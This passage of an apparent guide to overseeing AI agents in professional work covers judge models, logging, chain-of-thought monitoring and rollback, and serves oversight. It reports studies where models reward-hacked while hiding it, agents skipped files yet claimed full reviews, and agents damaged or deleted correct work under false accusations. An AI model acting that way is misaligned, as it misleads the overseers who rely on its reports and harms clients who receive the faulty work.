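Rahman and colleagues also trained their own judge, a small model called Scout with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs with every step labelled. Most steps in a run are correct, so a judge can look accurate by approving everything. Such a judge would score 50% on the average of two shares, the correct steps it approves and the wrong steps it catches. Scout's training multiplied the two shares instead, so a judge that approves every step in a failed run scores zero on those steps.

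Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the much larger models, but they demonstrate its practical value on an easier problem. An agent attempts the same task several times, Scout scores each whole run, and the harness keeps the highest-scoring run. On one set of terminal tasks, selecting runs this way raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among the same runs. On software repair, Scout raised the rate from 75.6% to 78.0%, compared with 75.8% for Gemini.

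A judge that chooses between complete runs can raise the success rate even if it can't identify where the bad run went wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of runs and tries each task twice. Both runs succeed 49% of the time, both fail 9% of the time, and only one succeeds 42% of the time. Picking a run at random gives a 70% success rate. A judge that picks the better run in three-quarters of the pairs with one success raises the rate to 80.5% (49% + 0.75 × 42%).

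Judging individual steps can still help in choosing among several attempts at a task. Fan and colleagues had judges choose among eight attempts at each web research task. DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning chose a successful attempt 56.6% of the time when it used only its predictions of the outcome, and 64.2% when it also used its labels for individual steps. Always choosing a successful attempt when there was one would have given 77.4%.

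Two runs cost about twice as much as one. The method also fails when every run contains the same error. If the agent labels the building gain "recurring" in all eight runs, the judge can only choose among eight wrong valuations. Even the highest-scoring run may not be good enough to send to a client. The terminal result is also less precise than it looks, because the set had only 89 tasks and the gain was seven or eight of them.

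A judge can also help by showing that a result is wrong and leaving the agent or a person to find the cause. The judge in the COBOL task found a bad output without tracing the reasoning that led to it. In the due-diligence case, a judge would only need to report that the earnings include income that did not appear in earlier years, and the accountant could then investigate why.

### Reviewers that check everything or nothing

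Many judges have tools and can choose how much evidence to look at. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) studied that choice in an experiment with 540 AI sessions, some drafting and some reviewing. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all, from recent financial filings. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts, such as a number from the wrong period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up lines from the filings one at a time.

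The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours (600 minutes). Nine lookups covered every figure and took 27 minutes. If a share q of drafts contained an error, skipping the check would lose an average of 600 × q minutes per draft, so checking everything was worthwhile when q was above 4.5% (27/600).

The reviewer followed this arithmetic almost exactly. When the instructions gave an error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, where the two costs were nearly equal, 54% of reviews covered every line, and at 10% and above, all of them did. Across all the rates, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, although a single lookup would have caught about a third of the planted errors.

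That behaviour is sensible if the stated error rate is right. In another test, 30% of the drafts were wrong but the instructions gave a rate of 3%. Compared with when it knew the true rate, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. At the stated values, it saved 21 minutes per brief but let through errors worth an average of 135 per brief (0.225 × 600).

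Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected the rate whenever it opened a line that exposed the error, so misreading was not the problem.

The harness should therefore decide which sources the judge must open, and reject a review if the judge didn't open them. It should also not tell the judge how reliable the agent is. A firm might add a statement such as "this agent passed its pilot" to be helpful, but the judge might then check less.

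Lijo, an independent researcher, tested only one reviewer model, using prices set in the instructions. The errors were planted, and the correct figures were available to look up. Lijo found no natural errors in 140 briefs from the drafting model. A reviewer that received no information about the drafts checked every line of 20 of them and corrected nothing. Drafting with the cheaper model and reviewing the result cost 2.2 times as much as having Claude Sonnet 5.5 write the brief alone, so automated review can waste money when the draft is already good.

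### Screening before a full review

Two-stage screening reduces the cost of using a judge. Every item goes through a cheap check, which passes most of them, and a more capable judge reviews only the flagged items.

Suppose a full review costs r per item, the screen costs s, and the screen sends a share e of the items to full review. The average cost per item is then s + e·r, compared with r for reviewing everything. Screening saves money when:

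s < (1 − e) × r

If the screen flags 10% of items, it saves money as long as it costs less than 90% of a full review. The more items it flags, the less it saves. In the TRAVERSE test, GPT-5.5 flagged about 69% of the software runs, so using it as a screen would save money only if it cost less than about 31% of a full review.

*Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested screening on mathematics and coding tasks. The screening model, Jev, chooses between fixed options without writing an explanation. It could pass a piece of work or send it to a full language model, which accepted the work or explained what to fix. The researchers planted errors to see which each check caught.

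| Check | Errors caught, mathematics | Correct work flagged, mathematics | Errors caught, coding | Correct work flagged, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full judge | 96.7% | 1.3% | 92.0% | 5.3% |
| Jev | 95.3% | 4.0% | 91.3% | 6.7% |
| Small general-purpose model | 61.3% | 0.0% | 44.7% | 0.7% |

With Jev as the screen, the system used 24–29% fewer language-model tokens on work with no planted errors and 15–22% fewer on work that had them. Final accuracy stayed within about 1.3 points of the version that used the full judge throughout. The small general-purpose model rarely flagged correct work, so a firm that compared the three on false alarms alone would choose it, but it was the worst of them because it missed so many errors.

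Suppose a firm has 1,000 extracted figures and labels, of which 20 are wrong. Suppose also that a full review costs $1 per item and the screen costs 2 cents. If Jev performs at its mathematics rates, it flags 19 of the 20 wrong items and 39 of the 980 correct ones, so 58 items go to full review. The table adds a weaker screen that catches only 60% of errors, and assumes that the full judge catches 96.7% of the wrong items it reviews.

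| | Full review of everything | Screen that catches 95.3% | Screen that catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in full review | 1,000 | 58 | 51 |
| Total cost | $1,000 | $78 | $71 |
| Errors the screen passes | – | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| Errors the full judge misses | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total errors missed | 0.7 | 1.6 | 8.4 |

Both screens save more than $900, so both pass the cost formula, which leaves out errors. The better screen lets through about 0.9 more errors than a full review would, so it saves about $1,000 per extra error. The weaker one saves only about $120 per extra error. A screen is worth using only if a missed error costs the firm less than the screen saves per extra error.

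Either figure might be acceptable for small expense items, but not for an item that could change the price by millions, so large items should skip the screen and go straight to full review. The firm should also measure the catch rate on its own work, because a screen that catches 95% of planted mathematical errors may catch far fewer wrong labels.

### From code to professional judgement

Most of this evidence comes from fields where an answer can be tested. The results on independent review and the gains from Scout come mainly from coding. The evidence on screening comes from coding and mathematics, and the study of false rejections used only mathematics problems with a numerical answer. A judge of software can run the program and show the agent a failure, as one did with the minus sign. When a lawyer asks whether a warranty is wide enough, or an accountant asks whether a profit will recur,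 the judge has nothing to run and can only read and give a second opinion.

Lijo's experiment used financial documents, but it tested only whether a reviewer would look up a figure, not whether it would interpret the figure correctly. The experiment is therefore good evidence for comparing extracted numbers with filings, but weak evidence for reviewing an adviser's conclusions. The customer conversations in AgentProcessBench required some judgement about what a policy allowed, and the best judges found the first error in about two-thirds of them.

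Some of the lessons probably carry over better than the numbers do. An agent that has misunderstood the word "recurring" will usually misunderstand it again when it rechecks its work, whether it is doing accounting or coding. But no one knows how much a separate judge helps in legal and advisory work. Until a firm has measured this, it should treat the judge's approval as a reason to check other work first, not as a substitute for the accountant's review.

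### Automated checks for the due-diligence report

| When | Check | Result for the building gain |
|---|---|---|
| After step 7 | Software compares the extracted totals with the accounts | Passes |
| After step 7 | Software flags large income items missing from the two previous years | Flags it |
| After step 7 | A different model labels each large item from the accounts, without seeing the agent's labels | Flags it if the labels differ |
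| After step 12 | A judge compares the adjustments with the brief and the accounts | May flag it |
| After step 16 | Software recalculates the valuation | Passes |
| Before step 20 | Software compares the report with the spreadsheet and opens every cited source | Passes |

The two most useful checks come just before the accountant's evidence review. The software test takes almost no resources to run and catches this error every time, but it would miss an unusual gain that resembled one from an earlier year. The second model might catch that gain. If its label differs from the agent's, the harness should send the item to the accountant, because asking the two models to agree could lead them to settle on the wrong label.

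She should still decide every large item, including those that pass the automated checks. An automated check, like a second signature, adds little protection if she looks less carefully at whatever has passed it. The review packet should therefore show her what the checks flagged, but withhold passing results until she has recorded her answer.

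## Logging a run so that its reasoning can be reconstructed

If every check misses the building gain, the buyer may ask a year later why the report counted it as recurring profit. The agent can't reliably answer that after the run, so the firm needs a log, a time-ordered record of what the agent read, wrote, did and was permitted to do. The firm must decide what to log before the run starts, because nobody can recover a tool result that the harness discarded.

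### Three records with different uses

A good log keeps apart what the agent did, what its conclusions rely on, and what it wrote about its thinking.

| Record | Who or what produces it | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The harness, as each event happens | The agent opened this version of the accounts at 10:42 | Whether the agent used what it read |
| Support | The agent or a person, linking each figure to a source or calculation | The source does or doesn't support the figure | Whether the agent reached the figure that way |
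| Stated reasoning | The model | The model wrote these words at this time | Whether the words describe the real reasons |

A reviewer needs the log of the agent's actions to see which files it never opened, and the recorded support for its figures to test them. The support is the most useful part of the log for a client, who can use it to trace the price back to a page of the accounts without trusting the agent or the firm.

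In court, the logged actions matter most, because a court often has to establish who did what and when. At Pinsent Masons, the saved messages showed that the AI tool, not the junior, had invented the rule.

The firm must also be able to show that nobody has changed the log. The harness should store the log where the agent can't edit it, and add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters entry 4, the code calculated from it will no longer match the one stored in entry 5. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so at each checkpoint the firm should also save the latest code outside the log, such as in the approval email. The codes can't show whether an entry was true when it was written. The agent could write that it checked note 9 when it didn't, so the harness should record the agent's actions itself.

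### Why a chain of thought is weak evidence

A model's answer doesn't have to follow from its chain of thought, the text it writes before it acts or answers, even though that text reads like a record of its reasoning. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, and a model can receive that reward even if its chain of thought omits something that influenced the answer.

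In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, they trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of the settings it mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

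Those models are now old, and the percentages don't describe current agents. More recent tests mostly compare an agent's account with its actions, which is easier than establishing its reasons. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites one such test, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap, so about 54% of all runs had an undisclosed gap. A list of the files the agent opened would reveal all of these gaps, whatever the agent wrote.

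*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also found a mismatch between reasoning and action in 43 of its 95 failed runs. Because of the study's limits, this is only a rough indication of how often the two differ. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the chain of thought had become harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra.

A reviewer should treat a chain of thought that mentions nothing suspicious as only weak evidence that nothing improper influenced the result. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an improper influence, such as the price a client hoped for, affected a valuation. If the model mentions such an influence 25% of the time when there is one, and never invents one, then a chain of thought that doesn't mention any lowers the chance only to about 16% (0.15 / 0.95).

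Chains of thought still help people find errors. If the due-diligence agent writes that it treated the gain as recurring because the accounts include it in operating profit, the accountant can find the faulty step in seconds. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) also uses the model's reasoning to work out whether the model or the software caused a failure. If the model identified the right repair but a tool rejected it because of its format, replacing the model would probably not solve the problem.

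The firm should keep the chain of thought where the provider makes it available and treat it as a source of leads, but it can't justify the conclusion. Anyone who doubts the 7.2 million should be able to open the accounts, see what produced each item and add up the recurring ones without reading the agent's reasoning.

### The fields that a log needs

| Field | What someone can check later |
|---|---|
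| Brief, with its version | Whether the agent followed the current instructions |
| Model and harness, with versions | Whether earlier tests of the agent apply to this run |
| Permissions | Whether the agent had authority for each action |
| Inputs, with document versions | Whether the agent read the right accounts |
| Tool calls and full results | What information reached the agent |
| Decisions, with stated grounds | Which entries are judgements, and whether the sources support them |
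| Earlier results used | Which later work inherits an error |
| Approvals, with name, time and file version | Who accepted what |
| Harness errors and how the run ended | Whether the software failed, and what produced the final answer |

Document versions are easy to leave out of a log. If the company sends corrected accounts on the day of the run, an entry that reads "annual accounts" won't show which set the agent used. A file name may not identify the version either, because people often save a new version under the old name, so the harness should record a code calculated from the file's contents.

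The links between results take more effort to log, because most software records events only in the order they happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* argues that a stored fact should carry its source version, the time the agent observed it, any uncertainty, and the conclusions that depend on it. When the fact changes, the firm knows which conclusions to reopen. The paper also cites *DeFA* by Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a method that follows such dependencies. It located the cause of failed runs better than judges that read the events in order.

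Much of the remaining information stays the same throughout a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording the prompts, tools, memory, checks, budget, recovery rules and points where a person takes over, to make comparisons between runs fair. The harness can store these once in a configuration file and put only the file's version in each log entry.

### The log entry for step 4

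| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step and time | Step 4, 10:42:07 to 10:42:31 |
| Brief | Version 2, approved by the partner, A. Malik, at 09:20 |
| Configuration | Version 14: model, harness, prompts and tools |
| Permissions | Read the project folder, write to the extraction table |
| Input | Annual accounts, version 1, with the code for that file |
| Tool call and result | Read file. Returned the income statement and note 9 in full |
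| Output | Extraction table, row 14: 1.2 million, "recurring" |
| Type of entry | Amount copied. Label judged |
| Stated ground for the label | "Included in operating profit" |
| Earlier results used | Plan from step 2 |
| Approval | None at this step. Next checkpoint after step 7 |
| Harness errors | None |

An investigator can learn a lot from this entry without knowing what the agent was actually thinking. The tool returned note 9 before the agent chose the label, so a missing document doesn't explain the mistake. The stated reason is true but doesn't support the label, because a company can include the gain from selling a building in operating profit even if it will never sell that building again. The approval field shows that nobody had accepted the label at this point.

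If the tool had returned only the income statement, the firm would instead need to make the harness supply the notes along with the main accounts. A better model might not have helped.

When a later step uses row 14, the agent has to record that in the later step's entry, because the original entry was written before that step happened. For example, the entry for step 10, where the agent adjusts the earnings, should list row 14 among the earlier results used.

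### When the software ends the run

Without the last field in that table, people can blame an agent for something it never did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found an example in Who&When, a public set of failed runs that researchers use to test methods for locating errors. The set includes 58 runs by Magentic-One, a system in which a managing agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code.

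In 26 of the 58 runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the managing agent, and the run crashed. In 25 of those, the experiment's software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The original labellers, who had to name the agent responsible for each failure, chose the managing agent in four of these 25 runs and another agent, usually the web browser, in 21.

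This result is more reliable than most of the study's other results because it comes from a simple text search of the raw records, not a model's judgement. It doesn't show how often such crashes happen in general, because the set contains only failed runs and none of the other system's 126 runs in the set had the crash.

A professional firm could have the same problem if its software were designed to always return something. Suppose the provider rejects a request at step 15, and the harness then sends the latest draft valuation to the report template. The number would look like the agent's conclusion, even though the agent had not finished calculating it.

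To detect this, the log needs to record the error code and message, the request that failed, and whether the agent or the harness ended the run. It also needs the identifier of the model response that contains the final answer. If no such response exists, no model wrote the answer. The harness can check this before delivery and hold any deliverable whose text doesn't match a recorded response or an approved edit.

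Some faults produce no error message. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares several harnesses and describes 34 runs in one of them, PI, that got stuck on a final command that never returned. PI had no default time limit for commands, so it gave no sign of the fault. If a log records a command only when it finishes, the stuck command won't appear, and the agent will seem to have stopped for no reason. So the harness should log the start and end of every command separately.

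The same study found that errors from the model provider cut off turns in 25 of Kimi K3's 62 runs with PI on one benchmark. In another test, an image editor hung in the same way under two harnesses, and Kimi K3 completed the task under only one. A firm that compares models by success rate alone could easily replace a good model because of a fault in its own software.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* lists less dramatic faults, including a command that loses track of its working folder, a summary that drops an instruction, and a run that ends before its tests. It attributes a failure to the harness when such a fault caused it and the model had either already found the right solution or solved the same task in another attempt. A firm without access to the chain of thought can still check for a successful attempt by rerunning the failed task a few times.

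### OpenTelemetry's common format

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software keeps about its own operation. A firm that uses these formats can send logs from different agents to one system and change that system later without rewriting everything. The basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation. The agent operations in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) include creating or invoking an agent, running a workflow, planning and using a tool.

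The conventions also say how strongly each field is required. This table uses the April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*:

| Information about an agent's run | Status |
|---|---|
| Operation and model provider | Required |
| Type of error | Required if the operation ended in one |
| Agent's name and version | Required when available |
| Model requested | Required when available |
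| Model that responded, response identifier, reason it stopped | Recommended |
| Instructions and messages | Only if the user opts in |

OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded because a general name can refer to several versions. In its example, software requests "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" responds. A firm that recorded only the requested name might not be able to tell which version did the work.

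The last row matters most for reconstructing a run. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a display of every prompt, response and tool call. But unless someone has turned on content recording, the log may show only that the agent's model call took 24 seconds and used 3,000 tokens. That helps an engineer investigating a slow system, but an accountant couldn't use it to check whether the agent saw note 9.

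The format is still changing. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved the AI conventions into a separate repository, and its *Gen AI* page now lists the old definitions only as moved. Wang reports that on 21 August the new repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release. Version 1.37 had already renamed the field for the model provider, according to Greptime's history of the conventions (2026). An auditor who has to keep files for seven years could search old logs for the new field name and find nothing, so the firm should store the format version with every log.

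To capture the whole run, the harness needs to keep its own log. Many firms route their model requests through a gateway, software that controls and records the traffic, but Wang points out that a gateway can't record planning, searches or tool use that doesn't pass through it. Wang's article appeared on the website of TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, so this admission is more persuasive than the article's praise for the product.

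The listed operations don't include a person's approval, so the firm will probably need its own fields for approvals, document versions and the reasons for decisions. Wang recommends keeping such fields alongside the standard ones. The conventions provide a standard place for a judge's score and explanation, which the firm can link to the response the judge assessed, but they don't expose the model's private reasoning.

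### What agent products disclose

A firm that buys an agent may not be able to get a log this detailed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers 30 widely used products as of 31 December 2025. It found that ten provide detailed records of actions with a visible chain of thought. Six show summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit.

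For many of the business products, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell whether a customer can monitor individual runs. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, and the developers of only four of the 30 products sent substantive comments. Some products may therefore keep better records than the index suggests. The index also excludes tools built for a single field, such as legal research, so it omits many products a law firm would consider.

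A summary of an agent's reasoning is a poor basis for review without a record of its actions, because it shortens text that was already weak evidence. Before buying a product, a firm could run one of its old projects through the product and export the log. If the log doesn't show which version of the accounts the agent opened and what the tool returned, the firm won't be able to answer the buyer's question later.

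Monitoring agents while they run is harder still. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that no mature system exists for doing this at the scale at which companies now use agents. Their article is an opinion piece, but the index partly supports their concern.

### Confidentiality and privilege

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a run contains much of the client's confidential material, including accounts, emails and draft advice, so the firm has to protect it as carefully as the client file. Wang advises settling five questions before turning on content recording: which systems may record content, what to remove, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who can retrieve it. The retention period also has to satisfy the firm's legal duties.

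One solution is to split the log. The full content stays in the client file, under that file's access rules, while an outside monitoring service receives only times, token counts, error types and an identifier for each step. Engineers can then see that step 15 crashed without reading the client's accounts. TrueFoundry's gateway can be set to remove inputs and outputs from the data it exports, though Wang warns that other fields may still need checking.

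If the client file contains the exact version of a document that the agent read, the log can include a link and the document's code instead of another copy. Web pages can change or disappear, so the harness should save a copy of each one the agent reads. The codes don't hide short entries well, because someone who knows that a label is either "recurring" or "one-off" can calculate both codes and see which one matches.

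Logs that contain legal advice need separate care. In many countries, legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about such advice. Suppose the project folder contains a lawyer's opinion on whether the seller would have to compensate the buyer for misstated profits. If the agent quotes that opinion in its log and the firm later gives the log to the seller, the buyer may lose the protection. The rules vary between countries, so a lawyer should decide what the agent can record and who can receive it.

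Keeping the support for each figure separate from legal analysis and chains of thought could let the firm show how it calculated the price without also handing over an agent's speculation about the weaknesses in its client's case. But the firm shouldn't assume that the rest will stay private. The Pinsent Masons junior probably didn't expect a judge to read 59 pages of conversations with an AI tool. Once a firm expects a dispute, it may also have to stop automatically deleting its logs.

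### Logs that are too long to read

A complete log is of little use if nobody can find anything in it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) collected 800 runs of agents doing research tasks, averaging 92.3 steps each, with about 73,000 tool calls in total. At half a minute per call, a person would need about 600 hours to read them all.

The record of a single run can also be too long to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* left out seven runs whose records were longer than 200,000 characters, because neither a person nor a model could read them in one pass. In English, 200,000 characters is about 33,000 words, which takes more than two hours to read at 250 words a minute. OpenTelemetry's developers stopped recording each message as a separate event because, as Greptime explains, long conversations produced so many events that searching them was painful.

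It is better to record everything and link each entry to the ones it relies on than to shorten the log, because the missing details might be the ones that explain an error. In the due-diligence case, the partner can start with the price in the report and follow the links back to the valuation, the adjusted earnings and row 14 of the extraction table. She reads four entries instead of the whole run, and at two minutes each she reaches step 4 in about eight minutes. At each checkpoint, she needs only a short review packet with links to the log for anything she doubts.

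A model can also search or summarise the log, but the partner should open the entries the model cites, since a summary can leave out the one that matters. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, automated systems for improving harnesses made little progress when they received only scores or brief summaries. When they could search full records and earlier versions of the software, they could find faults that recurred across dozens of runs.

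A firm can search its own logs the same way. Once it has traced the building gain to step 4, it can look for every other run in which an agent gave "included in operating profit" as its reason for labelling income "recurring", since some of those reports may already be with clients.

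## Correcting the work after an error is found

Suppose the reviews after steps 7 and 12 both miss the building gain. The agent has just finished step 16 and valued the company at 57.6 million. The accountant then happens to read in the board minutes that the company made 1.2 million by selling a building. She could change 57.6 million to 48 million in a minute, but the wrong label and the wrong earnings would still be in the agent's files, and the agent would use them to write the report.

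### From stopping the run to telling the client

| Action | In the due-diligence case |
|---|---|
| Stop the run | The harness holds step 17, blocks outgoing messages and saves a copy of the faulty work |
| Confirm the error | The accountant opens note 9 and the accounts for the two previous years |
| Find its origin | She follows the log from the price back to row 14 of the extraction table, which the agent wrote at step 4 |
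| List everything that depends on it | Adjusted earnings, valuation, and every note that gives recurring profit as 7.2 million |
| Correct the belief or the brief | She changes the label to "one-off" and adds a rule to the brief about income that is missing from earlier years |
| Redo the affected steps | The agent repeats the adjustments and the valuation |
| Check again | She compares the new earnings of 6 million with the accounts and rechecks the other large items |
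| Tell whoever relied on the work | The partner contacts anyone who has seen the 57.6 million |

The order matters because every step the agent takes after discovering the error adds to the work it will have to repeat. Also, if the accountant corrected the earnings before finding the error's origin, row 14 would still read "recurring", and the next agent to use the table could bring the error back. The firm may later need the copy of the faulty work to explain what went wrong. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, mostly on software, but the evidence doesn't cover the whole procedure on client work.

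### Confirming the error before changing anything

A report of an error can itself be wrong, and agents often damage correct work in response. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 365 tasks. In each one, the agent either inherited correct work or produced and verified it. A message or project file then attributed a later problem to that work. The evidence needed to check this was in an outside system that the agent couldn't reach, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the evidence.

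The researchers ran 14 models in Claude Code and measured damage by replaying a fixed set of later events on the final files. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the correct work in 12.5% of runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. Claude Opus 5 damaged it in 19.7%, and in more than half of those runs it had already cited evidence supporting the work. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol found no replacement certificate and recognised that the service needed the setting, but still deleted it, which cut off secure access to the site.

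Accusations from someone in authority did more harm than any other type of pressure in the study. If a partner writes "these earnings look too high", the agent may therefore lower the figure, whether or not the accounts support the change.

Mao and colleagues also tested three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four harnesses.

| Safeguard | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
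| Instruction to present new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work | 13.2% |
| Harness blocks irreversible actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 11.9% |
| Same block, but only after signs that the agent is accepting a false accusation | 10.8% |

A major limitation of these results is that every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that refused all corrections would have scored perfectly. The study can't show how many genuine corrections the safeguards would have blocked.

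Requiring evidence before changing an item still makes sense, because most checked items are correct. In the earlier example, where two of 40 labels were wrong, an agent that changed every label flagged by the same-model reviewer would fix fewer than two and spoil about 13 correct ones. The agent can tell the wrong labels from the correct ones by opening the accounts, but not from the reviewer's opinion alone.

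A correction should therefore name the entry, the page that contradicts it and the new value. For the building gain, these are row 14, note 9 and "one-off". If the evidence isn't available yet, the agent should leave the entry unchanged and mark it as disputed, and the harness should hold any work that depends on it. The rule should also apply to people, since a partner can misremember a client's accounts.

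### Counting the steps to redo

Because automated judges rarely name the exact step where a run went wrong, the accountant should follow the links in the log, which also show what the error has affected. Suppose they show that step 10 used row 14, and that steps 12, 14, 15 and 16 used results that came from step 10. The firm then has four ways to redo the work:

| Method | Steps the agent repeats | Number |
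|---|---|---|
| Start again | 1–16 | 16 |
| Return to the save point after step 3 | 4–16 | 13 |
| Correct the label and repeat the later phases | 4 and 8–16 | 10 |
| Correct the label and follow the links | 4, 10, 12 and 14–16 | 6 |

If the accountant had found the error at step 7, the agent would have had to repeat only step 4, which takes 10 minutes. Finding it at step 16 means repeating ten steps, which takes 100 minutes at the same rate, plus the 20-minute review that follows step 12. If the error were found after delivery, the agent would have to repeat 14 steps and the firm would have to write to the buyer.

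The six-step repair is safe only if the log contains every link. *REVISE* (2026), a system for handling changes that a user makes during a run, uses recorded dependencies to stop work that is no longer valid and redo only the affected part. It also rechecks results before releasing them. When the record is incomplete, it repeats more of the run, up to a full restart. A firm with gaps in its log should likewise choose the ten-step or 13-step repair.

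The accountant should recheck steps 5 to 7 even though the log doesn't show that they depend on row 14. The agent may have used its treatment of the building gain as a precedent for other income, such as the insurance payout in the earlier example.

The run may also contain an unrelated error. In 34 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a second, independent fault also reached the final result. In eight of those 34, the second fault was in the harness. Correcting one root error would not have fixed any of the 34 runs, so the new check has to cover the whole result, not only the corrected figure.

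### Why a save point is often not enough

One way to correct an error is to return the run to a save point, which is called a rollback. In the same study, the annotating model judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the first fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instruction again. In the other four, the error had reached state that several agents shared, which restoring one agent would not have changed. Nobody reran the tasks to test these judgements.

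Whether going back to step 3 is enough depends on why the agent chose the wrong label. If the agent misread note 9, going back might be enough, because it could read the note correctly the second time. But if the plan from step 2 includes the instruction "treat everything in operating profit as recurring", the agent will probably label the gain the same way again, because the save point after step 3 contains that plan. In that case, the accountant has to correct the plan before the agent resumes.

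The agents' own responses during these runs never removed the faulty state completely, and only four of the 34 removed part of it. So before a firm accepts that an error is gone, it should look for the wrong belief everywhere the agent has stored it, including its notes and summaries.

A rollback can also leave behind material that the agent continues to use. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that rewinding the conversation alone doesn't restore the files, and that a complete rollback must also clear the abandoned steps from the session history and undo unconfirmed entries in the agent's long-term memory. Otherwise the agent could go back to step 3 and then read its own note, written in a later step, that recurring profit is 7.2 million.

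The model provider's server can also retain traces of abandoned text, because it saves time by storing calculations for text it has already processed. In an audit cited in the same paper, these stored calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding them fixed the problem every time. Most professional firms couldn't check for this themselves, so they should ask the supplier what a rollback clears.

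### Going back with a note from the failed attempt

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores an agent's context and working files together. The system creates a save point each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it sees a list of earlier save points with a summary of what happened after each. It chooses one and writes a note about what it learned from the failed attempt, such as which assumptions proved wrong and what to try instead. The system then restores the files and context from that point and adds the note. It reuses the recorded results of earlier steps instead of running them again.

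To test the system, the researchers built MettleBench, a set of 82 software engineering tasks with an average of 7.8 requirements each. After each submission, a program showed the agent the first requirement the submission had failed. A run ended in failure after five consecutive submissions failed on the same requirement.

| After a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
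| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Use AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows why it can help to go back only partway. The agent had to repair some software and catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately faulty and had to stay unchanged. An agent that continued after its mistake had repaired the software correctly, but had used a wrong setting that overwrote the six files, which it couldn't recreate exactly. An agent that started again recovered the files but lost the repairs, and failed in 26 further attempts. AgentRewind returned to the point just before the cataloguing, which kept the repairs and restored the files. With the note's warning about the setting, the agent then completed the task.

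Partial restoration worked worse than no rollback, which gave GPT-5.4 a success rate of 62.2%. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the context but not the files, the rate fell from 87.8% to 43.9%. When they restored both but left out the note, it fell to 51.2%. In a separate test, AgentRewind rescued 15 of 50 failed runs, while continuing from the failed state rescued four of the same 50.

This is strong evidence for storing files and context together, at least in software. Whether it applies to professional work is less certain. The researchers designed both the system and the main benchmark, although AgentRewind also came first on an existing one, Terminal-Bench 2.0, scoring 83.1% against 78.7% for continuing. More importantly, a program notified the agent when its work was wrong. The due-diligence agent receives no such message about the building gain, so it would have no reason to go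 back until the accountant stopped it.

The note can also carry the error into the new attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that AgentRewind doesn't explicitly model whether the information it keeps is still valid after a rollback. A note such as "Extraction was correct, recurring profit 7.2 million, recheck the valuation" would undo the benefit of returning to step 3. A better note would be "Note 9: the 1.2 million came from a building sale, with no similar income in the two previous years. Label it one-off." The accountant should approve the note before the agent resumes, because the agent that writes it may still be working from the error.

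### Letting a correction finish

Once the agent starts a correction, further reviews can interrupt it. *ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write a short program to carry out a task, with a reviewing model checking the program as it runs. The study compared reviewers that could change nothing, the details of the next tool call, or all the remaining work.

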